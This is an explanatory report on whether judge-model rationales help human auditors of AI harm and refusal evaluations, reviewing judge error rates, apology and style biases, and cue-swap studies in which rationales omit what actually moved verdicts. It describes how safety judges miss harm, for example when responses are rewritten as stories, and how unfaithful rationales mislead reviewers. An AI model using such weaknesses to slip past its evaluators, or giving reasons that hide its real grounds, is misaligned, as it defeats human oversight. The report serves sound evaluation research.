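# Do Judge-Model Rationales Help or Mislead Human Auditors of AI Safety Evaluations?

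## What is a judge rationale, and what does a human auditor do with it?

AI safety evaluations test what a language model does when a request is dangerous or only looks dangerous. An evaluation team sends the model many prompts and scores each answer, usually for whether it gives harmful help or whether it refuses. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so teams often use a second language model as the judge. The judge model compares an answer with a question or a rubric and returns a verdict, such as "harmful" or "refused". It usually also writes a rationale, a passage that argues for the verdict.

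Judge models make mistakes, so people check a sample of their work. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models decline requests (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge labelled 3,200 responses and two of the researchers coded 100 by hand. An auditor is a person who checks a judge's verdicts. The auditor compares verdicts with the reference label, which is the label that counts as correct, and a verdict that differs from it is a judge error.

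It is unclear whether auditors should read the rationale while they check the judge's verdict. Reading it may help them quickly find the sentence that decides the case, or it may persuade them to accept a wrong verdict. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people auditing harm or refusal scores saw rationales, so any answer has to rely on evidence from related settings. The judging procedure is better understood because the makers of evaluation tools document it.

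### From prompt to verdict

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic operation as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the output under evaluation, $C$ is the context that the team supplies (a rubric, perhaps a reference answer) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. A judge of this plain kind cannot look anything up. If $x$ and $C$ lack the decisive fact, the verdict rests on whatever the model happens to know.

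In practice, the judge receives everything in one long prompt. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that contains a grading instruction, a scale explaining each possible score, the question, and the response. Only the question and response change from item to item. They compared this design with more elaborate pipelines on essays, biology tasks and the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, and the simple design did best overall.

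Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works similarly. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect's default template takes the question, the answer, a criterion and instructions. The instructions ask the judge to reason first and end with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Software then extracts the last grade in the judge's output, to avoid using an earlier one that the judge may have echoed while reasoning or that the tested model may have planted in its answer. Items in refusal tests often have no individual right answer, so the team can write one criterion into the template and apply it to every item. If the software finds no readable grade, the item stays unscored. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes the grader as "the measurement instrument", which makes an audit something like a calibration check.

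### Harm and refusal are separate questions

A harm score measures whether an answer gives dangerous help, and a refusal score measures whether it withholds the help the user asked for. On dangerous prompts the two are often correlated, because a model that refuses has usually done no harm. On harmless prompts they are not, because a refusal is safe but still a failure. Anthropic therefore reports two figures for its model Claude Opus 5, the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal on benign ones.

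Rubrics also differ in how they treat refusal. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards), has separate judge prompts for harm and refusal. The harm judge chooses "harmful" only if the response materially assists a harmful request. The refusal judge chooses between "refuse" and "answer", and must choose "answer" if the response gives useful help, even when caution surrounds it. Other rubrics combine the two questions. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reprints the prompt of StrongREJECT, a well-known jailbreak scorer, under which the judge first decides whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and specific the response was. Under that prompt, a response with no specific, useful information counts as a refusal, whatever its tone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) leaves refusal out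 of its headline dimensions and scores responses for "legitimization" and "enablement", which roughly mean making a hazard seem acceptable and helping to bring it about.

An auditor who does not know which question the judge was answering cannot tell a right verdict from a wrong one.

### A worked example: moss on a garden path

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model refuses harmless requests that contain an alarming word. In one invented prompt, a user asks how to kill the moss on a garden path. The model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't recommend a chemical treatment without knowing what grows nearby. Pour boiling water over the moss, leave it for a day, scrub it off with a stiff brush and sweep dry sand into the joints."

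The rubric has two labels, "refused" and "answered", and "refused" applies only to responses that withhold useful help. The judge returns "refused" with this rationale: "The assistant opens with an apology and states that it cannot make a recommendation. It declines the user's central request and offers only general caution, so the response withholds the help that the user wanted."

The rationale reads well, but its verdict is wrong. The user now knows how to get rid of the moss, so the reference label is "answered". The rationale's first sentence is accurate except that it leaves out the word "chemical". Its second sentence is false, as anyone can see by rereading the reply with that sentence in mind.

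Li and colleagues noticed that models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or the reverse, so they score what the response does and treat an apology as an optional part of a refusal. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, found the same problem in logs of AI agents attempting cybersecurity challenges. A search for words such as "sorry" missed clear refusals in other wording, and some agents balked at first but carried on later. Their rubric therefore has four levels, including "partial refusal" for an agent that shows some reluctance but makes meaningful progress. The moss reply would probably be a partial refusal under that rubric, and one of their sample outputs also marks a case of this sort as "true" in a yes-or-no refusal field. The moss verdict is an error only under the two-label rubric, so the auditor needs that rubric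 at hand.

Here the mistake makes the tested model look more cautious than it is. If the request had been dangerous, the same mistake would have meant recording harmful compliance as a safe refusal.

### Before the verdict, after it, or no argument at all

Language models write one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what precedes it. Inspect's default instructions put the rationale first, so it can influence the verdict. Other judges answer first. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, makes Inspect Scout, a companion tool for analysing transcripts. An example in Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* takes the first word of the judge's output as the verdict and keeps the whole output as the explanation. A rationale written after that first word can support or contradict the recorded verdict but can't change it. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri,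 Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that judges comparing two responses opened with one choice but reasoned their way to the other on 0 to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. Software that reads only the first word would record the abandoned choice, and an auditor could spot the mismatch by reading the rationale but not from the verdict alone.

Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the judge for its explanation before its verdict. They expect this to make the reasoning more faithful and the verdict easier to verify, though with less benefit for models that already reason internally before they write. A rationale is faithful if it states the factors that actually produced the verdict, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Putting the explanation first gives it a chance to be faithful but doesn't guarantee it, especially for models with internal reasoning,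 which may do much of that reasoning before the first visible word. Watcher, a monitoring tool from Apollo Research, treats the judge's thinking, written explanation and summary as separate optional outputs.

An evidence excerpt is a passage quoted or highlighted from the scored output or a source, with no argument or verdict attached. For the moss reply, the sentence about boiling water would be an excellent excerpt. An excerpt can mislead through selection alone, as it would if the judge quoted only the apology. Dubois and colleagues want judges to cite the relevant section because judges sometimes report content that is plainly absent, and a citation gives the human reviewer something to check.

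### Three ways to show the same item

In blind review, an auditor sees the moss prompt, the reply and the rubric, but nothing from the judge. With ordinary attention, the auditor notices the instructions for removing moss and labels the reply "answered". The team then compares that label with the judge's.

If the auditor also sees the judge's one-word verdict, "refused", they have to decide whether to overturn it instead of judging from scratch. The apology at the top fits the verdict, so a hurried auditor may stop reading there.

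In the fullest view, the auditor sees both the verdict and the rationale. The rationale gives the auditor a reason to stop reading at the apology, which could make them more likely to accept the verdict. But it also includes the claim that the reply offers "only general caution", and an auditor who checks this against the text will find it false. Both reactions are plausible, and the example can't show which is more common.

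To isolate the effect of the rationale, a study must compare audits with the verdict alone to audits with the verdict and rationale. Comparing blind review with a view of both changes two things at once, so a drop in performance might come entirely from the verdict. The verdicts must also be the same in both conditions, so the study should not compare a judge that writes rationales with one told to skip them. That instruction changes the judging itself. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges told to give only a decision were generally less consistent than judges that explained themselves first. Instead, the study can run the judge once, with rationales, and hide them from a random half of the auditors or on a random half of the items.

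### What current tools put on the screen

Inspect's viewer lists the test items with their scores, and a reviewer can filter them, for example to show only those marked incorrect. Each item has separate tabs for the messages and the scoring. According to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, the scoring tab contains the input, target, answer and explanation. A reviewer can therefore read the conversation before the rationale, but will usually have seen the score already. Blind review takes a little planning. UK AISI documents an option to run an evaluation with scoring deferred, which would let people label the answers before the judge scores them, and another to edit scores afterwards.

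Petri, a toolbox for alignment tests, shows the reader more of the judge's prose. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs. It is now at version 3. One model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript. (Petri's documentation uses "auditor" for the model that runs the scenario, not for the human who reads the results.) According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge reads a transcript with numbered messages and gives each dimension, such as sycophancy, a score from 1 to 10 and a justification that cites message numbers. The viewer shows the transcript beside the judge's scoring, with a summary and a list of highlights, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. Meridian Labs intends the highlights to let a reader follow the audit without opening the full transcript. This saves time, but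 it also lets the judge choose what the person checking it reads. In earlier documentation, Petri's *Scorer*, each highlight pairs a quotation with the judge's description of it, so the highlights are close to evidence excerpts but not quite the same.

*Interpreting Results* mentions a justification in Petri's display only for scores above 1, although the worked example in *Petri Concepts* also gives a line for a score of 1. If the judge overlooks something and gives a 1, the reviewer may find little or no rationale. Items with and without rationales in existing logs would then also differ in their scores, so comparing them would not show how the rationales affected auditors.

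Meridian Labs' *Workflow* describes two editors for labelling transcripts in Scout, one in the plain transcript view and one beside the judge's result, where people can also see the judge's explanation and links to the cited messages. It calls labelling beside the result "often very natural", but Dubois and colleagues, three of whom work at Meridian Labs, advise that raters should ideally not see the judge's output. The documentation is the closest available evidence to the auditor's real situation, but it only describes the displays and does not measure the people using them.

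### Measuring an audit

In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts on a two-label test, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. An auditor can err by letting a wrong verdict stand or by overturning a right one. The catch rate is the share of wrong verdicts that auditors overturn, and the false overturn rate is the share of right verdicts that they overturn. In blind review, an auditor's label that differs from the judge's counts as an overturn. The figures below are invented.

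| What the auditor does or sees | Wrong verdicts overturned (of 10) | Right verdicts overturned (of 90) | Catch rate | False overturn rate | Correct final labels (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Blind review | 7 | 8 | 70% | 8.9% | 89 |
| Verdict alone | 6 | 5 | 60% | 5.6% | 91 |
| Verdict plus rationale | 2 | 1 | 20% | 1.1% | 91 |

Judged by the last column, rationales make no difference, and blind review is worse than not reading at all. The catch rates give another picture: with rationales in view, auditors miss eight of the ten errors. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If $e$ is the judge's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false overturn rate, then

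$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - e)(1 - f) + e\,c$$

When $e$ is 10%, the catch rate has a weight of only 0.1 in accuracy, and the false overturn rate has a weight of 0.9. A 40-point fall in the catch rate therefore lowers accuracy by four points, which four fewer false overturns per 100 verdicts would offset. This distortion grows as the judge improves. Meridian Labs handles the same imbalance in scoring judges by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on the two classes. For auditors, balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of correct verdicts left standing. It is about 77% when auditors see the verdict alone and about 59% when they also see the rationale.

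In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points. Eight uncaught judge errors in a hundred could obscure a difference of that size if they fell mostly on one side of the comparison.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer that the person would have rejected unaided, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The false overturns in the table measure underreliance. Measuring overreliance also requires the blind row, because auditors would have missed some of the eight uncaught errors even without the judge's help. Blind reviewers caught seven errors and auditors with rationales caught two, a net loss of five. Showing the verdict alone accounts for one of those five, and adding the rationale accounts for the other four.

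Real audits are rarely this simple. On a four-level rubric, an auditor may replace a wrong verdict with another wrong label. Errors can also be scarce. Li and colleagues' judge matched the human label for compliance on 95 of 100 responses, so each of the remaining five would change the catch rate by 20 percentage points.

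## What mistakes do judge models make when scoring harm and refusal?

Li and colleagues report five errors in 100 for their refusal judge, which is near the good end of the published range. At the bad end, some judges miss most of the harmful responses they score. Most of the studies below test judges on harm or refusal, so their material is close to what an auditor reviews. They provide less direct evidence about rationales, because many of these judges return only a label or a probability and none of the studies measures how auditors respond to a rationale. Claims about what a rationale could expose are therefore inferences from the kind of error.

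### Missed harm and false alarms

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained only for this task. The other three were small open chat models, which Gao told to answer "Yes" or "No".

Precision is the share of "harmful" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The chat models had precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but recall of only 0.06 to 0.65. The classifier had precision of 0.835 and recall of 0.974.

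Counts make these figures easier to use. One chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, had precision of 0.940 and recall of 0.174, with 47 correct "harmful" verdicts. It follows that

$$\text{harmful responses} = \frac{47}{0.174} \approx 270, \qquad \text{responses flagged} = \frac{47}{0.940} = 50$$

So the chat model missed 223 of the 270 harmful responses and raised 3 false alarms among the 326 harmless ones. By the same calculation, the classifier missed 7 and raised 52 false alarms. By the human labels, 45% of the responses were harmful. The harmful share would be 8% using the chat model's labels and 53% using the classifier's.

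The verdicts most worth checking also differ between the two judges. Only 3 of the chat model's 50 "harmful" verdicts were wrong, compared with 223 of its 546 "not harmful" verdicts. A team that checked only flagged responses to save time would find the chat model right 94% of the time and miss those 223 errors. For the classifier, the flagged responses are the ones to check, because 17% of its "harmful" verdicts were wrong, compared with 2.5% of its "not harmful" verdicts.

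I would not carry a recall of 0.06 over to a frontier judge.

Gao used small, compressed chat models and did not tune their prompts. Gao acknowledges that the prompt wording may explain part of the low recall.

The HarmBench classifier does not always over-flag. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses to jailbreak attempts, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 and raised only 6 false alarms. Most of the responses it missed were fake news, fake reviews and similar misinformation.

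| Study | Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | 223 of 270 | 3 of 326 |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 7 of 270 | 52 of 326 |
| Wan and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 21 of 48 | 6 of 992 |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 3 of 48 | 20 of 992 |
| Wan and colleagues | OpenAI Moderation | 35 of 48 | 45 of 992 |

The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful responses, but an auditor who sampled 100 responses at random would see only about 11 contested ones.

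### Accuracy near chance on contested responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) looked almost entirely at hard cases. The team put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, directly and through four kinds of jailbreak. A first judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, scored the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 responses itself and hired labellers, who had passed a ten-item quiz, to label another 4,272. Both groups used a five-level scale on which partial compliance and above counted as harmful.

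Of these 6,642 responses, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. By those counts, 78% of the first judge's flags were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

The team then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy depended on the combination of tested model and test type. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% for a larger Gemma model's. For Llama's responses, the chance that JailJudge, which gives graded scores, scored a harmful response above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the jailbreak. These rankings are too poor for a different cutoff to make the judge accurate.

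These near-chance figures apply to the filtered sample, not to a whole evaluation. The filter removed the plain refusals that make up most of a typical run and that judges usually score correctly. It also removed any harm that the first judge had missed, so the study provides little evidence about missed harm.

False alarms distort results more when an evaluation makes many attempts and counts a success if the judge flags any one of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, the judge would flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time.

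### Judges in late 2026

Newer judges can do much better. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that act in physical settings understand and respond to risk. Two experts and several candidate judges scored 400 responses using the same reference answers and criteria. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' consensus, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87 on one track and 0.86 on the other. Its false-positive rates were 4.5% and 5.9%. The reference answers probably helped a good deal, and many harm tests have none.

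*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability. On one human-labelled set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and raised no confident false alarms. A separate human audit of 200 responses found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. Frontier judges, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at most one of the ten.

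Another judge had already got those ten cases wrong, so they don't measure the frontier models' general recall. They suggest that judges tend to miss the same cases. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. This overlap makes a second judge a weaker check. Some of the ten labels may instead be debatable, since the two human annotators initially disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses.

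Some judge models mostly miss harm, while others mostly report harm that isn't there. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-specialised model Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. Another judge flagged acceptable answers more often than it missed violations. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and it overcounted harm in all five of its errors.

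### Errors that the answer itself reveals

Errors like the moss verdict are the easiest to correct, and they occur in real refusal scores. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, then used keywords and a small Gemma model to detect refusals. Human annotators who could not see the judge's reasoning found a substantive answer in 136 of 500 responses flagged as refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 91% agreement between a pair of judges and a human on 89 responses, mostly sampled where errors seemed likely. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the response a refusal and the human labelled it compliance.

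Apologies are one likely cause of judges' mistakes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer, allowing ties. In one test, the responses were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology by a net 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the version without it by a net 49 points, and the apology had little effect on Command R Plus.

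The effect shrank when the judges compared responses from two different models, which is closer to normal use. Adding apologies to one model's responses then moved its win rate by up to 15 points. Paraphrasing the responses to be longer, with the same meaning, moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, although some judges marked the longer version down by up to 25 points in the near-identical pairs. The judges were 2024 models choosing between responses, so the effects may differ in size for a current judge that scores one response at a time.

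A response's style can also make judges miss harm. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news copy or stories. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels almost perfectly. In story form, however, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% (from 6 harmful responses to 18), and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses but raised more false alarms. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. Deliberate attempts to fool a judge can raise its error rate far more than ordinary changes of style do.

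A rationale could expose an apology error, as in the moss example, but it is less likely to help with missed harm. A judge that overlooks a dangerous passage may write a rationale that never mentions it, so the auditor wouldn't know from the rationale where to look. Reading the answer is the dependable way to catch both errors, though it isn't foolproof. In Gao's check of 80 harmful responses, an opening refusal sentence twice misled a human annotator too.

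### Errors that only the policy reveals

Some verdicts look sensible but contradict the rubric. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, altered safety policies. One altered policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. In a multilingual test set, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%, so at least one verdict in ten still followed the old policy.

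The judges were also about as accurate with no policy in the prompt as with the standard one, which suggests they were largely applying a boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, the judges became more than twice as responsive to the altered policies. In most of these tests, the judges scored users' requests rather than models' responses, but the researchers found a similar pattern for responses.

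A rationale is most useful here. If it states the rule the judge applied, such as "any discussion of self-harm is unsafe", auditors who have the policy at hand can immediately see that the rule conflicts with it. Otherwise, they may find the rule persuasive.

Sometimes the policy does not specify how to score a response. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares WildGuard's refusal labels with those of three people. The disputed responses asked for clarification, corrected the question's premise, or admitted a limitation before giving partial help. A written rule can settle many such cases in advance. The criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count a response as compliance if it gives the requested harmful content after a disclaimer or gives harmful specifics in a fictional frame.

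The studies also use different rules for harm. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers rated whether a model went along with a request, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run. Wan and colleagues applied a similar standard to weapons and hacking but required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news. The same judge verdict on a response can therefore count as an error in one study and as correct in the other.

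The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more out of 5, one judge's scores gave a rate of 4.6%. When they counted only 5s, the rate fell to 1.3%. The judge's rationales would have been the same under either cutoff, so reading them could not reveal a badly chosen one.

### Errors that need context or expert knowledge

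An auditor who has the answer and the policy may still lack a fact needed to score the answer, such as the meaning of a new term. Alloula and colleagues tested judges on English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. An auditor who doesn't know the term needs the same explanation. A rationale could help by stating what the judge took the term to mean, which at least gives the auditor something to look up.

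Judging a voice agent's safety may require a lot of context. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations. On two safety measures, one of them for irreversible actions, the human scores were about three to six times the judges' scores in telecom and 1.06 to 1.75 times in retail. The researchers conclude that people recorded far more safety events than the judges did. All three annotators gave high safety scores in telecom, so the gap there is not due to one unusually strict person.

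The human annotators had an ideal version of each conversation beside the real one and spent roughly 24 to 36 minutes on each case. Few auditors of harm scores work that way. The comparison uses averages, so it can't show which individual verdicts were wrong. One annotator's average for "safety recall" was 1.043, although an ordinary recall cannot exceed 1, so the ratios are a rough guide at best. This evidence is also less directly relevant than the rest, because it concerns mishandled service calls rather than harmful text or refusals.

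Reference labels can also be wrong because annotators lack expertise. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A rationale that confidently repeats the claim would not help this annotator, and might make them more likely to accept it. A rationale that identified the claim as one to check could help, but the auditor would still need a source or a specialist.

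Even trained annotators disagree, as the 29 disputed items in Lee and colleagues' audit show. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges agreed with the human majority only 62% to 71% of the time, but some of that gap may be because the people received detailed training and examples that the judges did not. An audit cannot establish a very low error rate when its reference labels are uncertain.

### Verdicts that change on a second run

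A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. Many teams set it to zero and expect the judge to give the same verdict each time. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this with an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool left temperature unset, so the provider used its default of 1.0, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed in up to about half of 20 runs. Even when Tamba forced the model to always pick the most likely next token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed.

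The problem is smaller across a wider set of items. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that between 0% and 5.7% of votes changed at temperature zero, depending on the judge, while overall win rates moved by less than one point. They attribute the changes partly to tiny numerical differences in how servers process batches of requests, which can alter a verdict when the judge rates two options almost equally.

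Newer models' scores may be harder to repeat because some of these models no longer let users lower the temperature. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have the setting. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of coursework grading rather than safety, GPT-5 had to run at a temperature of 1. Only 13% of its grades matched exactly across five runs, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

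An auditor can't detect this kind of error from the answer or a single rationale, and has to run the judge again. Rationales can also vary when the verdict is stable. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) reports 1,000 runs of a rule-based content moderation judge on each of 100 contested cases. At a low temperature, the decision to approve or remove never changed, but the reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half the cases. In those cases, the rationale an auditor sees is one of several that the judge could have produced for the same verdict.

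## Does the rationale state the real reasons for the verdict?

When a judge model repeats a verdict but gives a different argument each time, an auditor has reason to doubt that every argument describes what produced the verdict. The auditor cannot find out by reading the rationales, because they are generated text and contain no record of the computation behind the verdict.

An auditor can't tell from the wording of the moss rationale whether it is faithful. Suppose the apology at the top of the reply caused the judge to answer "refused". The rationale begins with that apology, so it would be largely faithful, though the verdict would still be wrong. Now suppose the judge's prompt also contained a note that the reply came from an overcautious model, and the judge would not have answered "refused" without it. The same rationale would be just as plausible but no longer faithful, because it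 leaves out the note.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing what the judge sees. The method comes from work on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models biased towards an answer wrote reasoning that justified it without revealing the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put the correct answer into prompts as a hint and found that reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applies the method to judge models.

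### The cue-swap test

The test starts with two answers to the same question. The researcher attaches an irrelevant label to each, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other, and asks the judge to pick the better answer and give a short reason. Then the researcher swaps only the labels and asks again. A judge that responds only to the answers should pick the same one both times.

The verdict shift rate measures how much swapping the labels changes the verdicts, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the label. If the shift rate is high and the acknowledgment rate is low, the labels affected verdicts but the rationales left that out.

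*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) defines the shift rate in two ways. The methods section defines it as the share of pairs whose verdict changes after the swap. The table captions define it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two labellings. The tables must use the second definition, because some of the values are negative.

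The raw rates in *The Silent Judge* show the difference this makes. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72% of factual pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, which gives a shift of 30 points. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the judge follows the newer label both times, and $b$ the share in which it follows the older label both times. Then

$$\text{reported shift} = a - b, \qquad \text{verdicts changed} = a + b$$

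With rates of 72% and 42%, anywhere from 30% to 86% of verdicts could have changed, so the reported shift is a minimum. The shift can also be near zero when verdicts move in opposite directions and offset each other, although this offsetting has the advantage that random changes tend to cancel out.

### Labels that move verdicts and go unmentioned

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges on two datasets, with 100 pairs per dataset in each condition. ELI5 contains plain-language answers to factual questions, and LitBench contains short creative writing. The labels gave the supposed source or date of a text, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The table shows some of the results.

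| Judge | Label | Dataset | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | Factual | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual | -3 | 46% |

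The dates changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on factual questions, but none of its rationales mentioned a date. Someone who read every rationale to find out whether the dates affected the verdicts would have concluded that they didn't.

Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned the date more often, in 57% of cases, but the date still shifted its choices by 32 points. The 57% rate also doesn't show that those rationales were faithful, because it covers every pair, and the mentions may not be in the pairs where the date changed the verdict. The ethnicity row illustrates this problem, since 46% of Qwen3-235B's rationales mentioned the author's ethnicity, though ethnicity had almost no net effect on its choices. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures acknowledgment in chat models' solutions to maths problems, likewise notes that mentioning a bias does not establish that the written reasoning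 drove the answer.

Shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual questions (23 points on average versus 18), and mentions were rarer (2% versus 10%). Labels may have more influence when the answers themselves don't settle the verdict. If so, they would affect borderline harm cases more than clear ones, but that is a guess based on a different task.

The earlier experiment tested only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with source and date labels, and found no acknowledgment of the labels in any condition. The largest source effect was Gemini's 22-point preference for stories labelled as human-written over those labelled as machine-written. GPT-4o's date results are identical in the two papers, so they should count as one finding.

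In both experiments, the judges had to give their choice first and then a short reason, which can omit a minor influence without being misleading about the main one. This format is fairly close to what an auditor reads, a brief argument attached to a verdict. But all the judges are now old models, and they were choosing between ordinary answers or stories, which is quite different from scoring harm.

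### Explanations that change while the verdict stays put

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined judges' explanations as well as their verdicts. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most tests the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so they differed little in quality. In four conditions, the judges saw no labels, labels presented as true (one summary from a language model, one from traditional software), the same labels reversed, or an uninformative badge. In a fifth, they judged under reversed labels and then learned the "true" ones.

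After the reveal, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Under a stricter procedure, they changed 5% to 22%. In that procedure, the judge had to write notes with quoted evidence, and these were locked before it gave scores and a verdict.

Some of the gap has other causes, so it supports putting evidence first less strongly than it appears to. Reversed labels alone hardly moved the ordinary judges towards the favoured summary, so the reveal may have worked partly by prompting judges to reconsider. None of the five conditions tested this by having judges give a second verdict with the labels unchanged. The locked procedure also declared a tie on most pairs with equal content (82% to 94% when the judges saw no labels), which left less for a label to overturn.

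Explanations changed even when verdicts did not. Tapwal and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between an explanation written with labels and one written without them, where 0 means identical, though I would not take these figures literally.

By the paper's formula, it requires a cosine similarity of about -0.5 to -0.6, so the numerical representations of the two texts would point in largely opposite directions. Two explanations of the same comparison should not differ that much. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. The wording probably changed a good deal, as it did for the content moderation judge with stable decisions and unstable reasoning, but the size of the change is uncertain.

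### Newer judges

Some biases of older judge models have faded in newer ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared judges from 2024 and 2026 on the same prompts. They subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt again, a correction that the cue-swap studies lack. After this correction, swapping the order of two answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 in 100 for each of the five 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

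Other cues still swayed the 2026 judges, which reacted to an emotional tone and rated good answers less favorably when they contained an invented citation. Averaged over twelve tests, the judges erred on 8.6 to 11.3 more prompts per 100 than noise would explain, depending on the judge. Some of these apparent errors may be sound judgment, since a fake citation is a decent reason to distrust an answer. The judges wrote short explanations, but Lukassen and colleagues did not check whether the explanations mentioned the cues.

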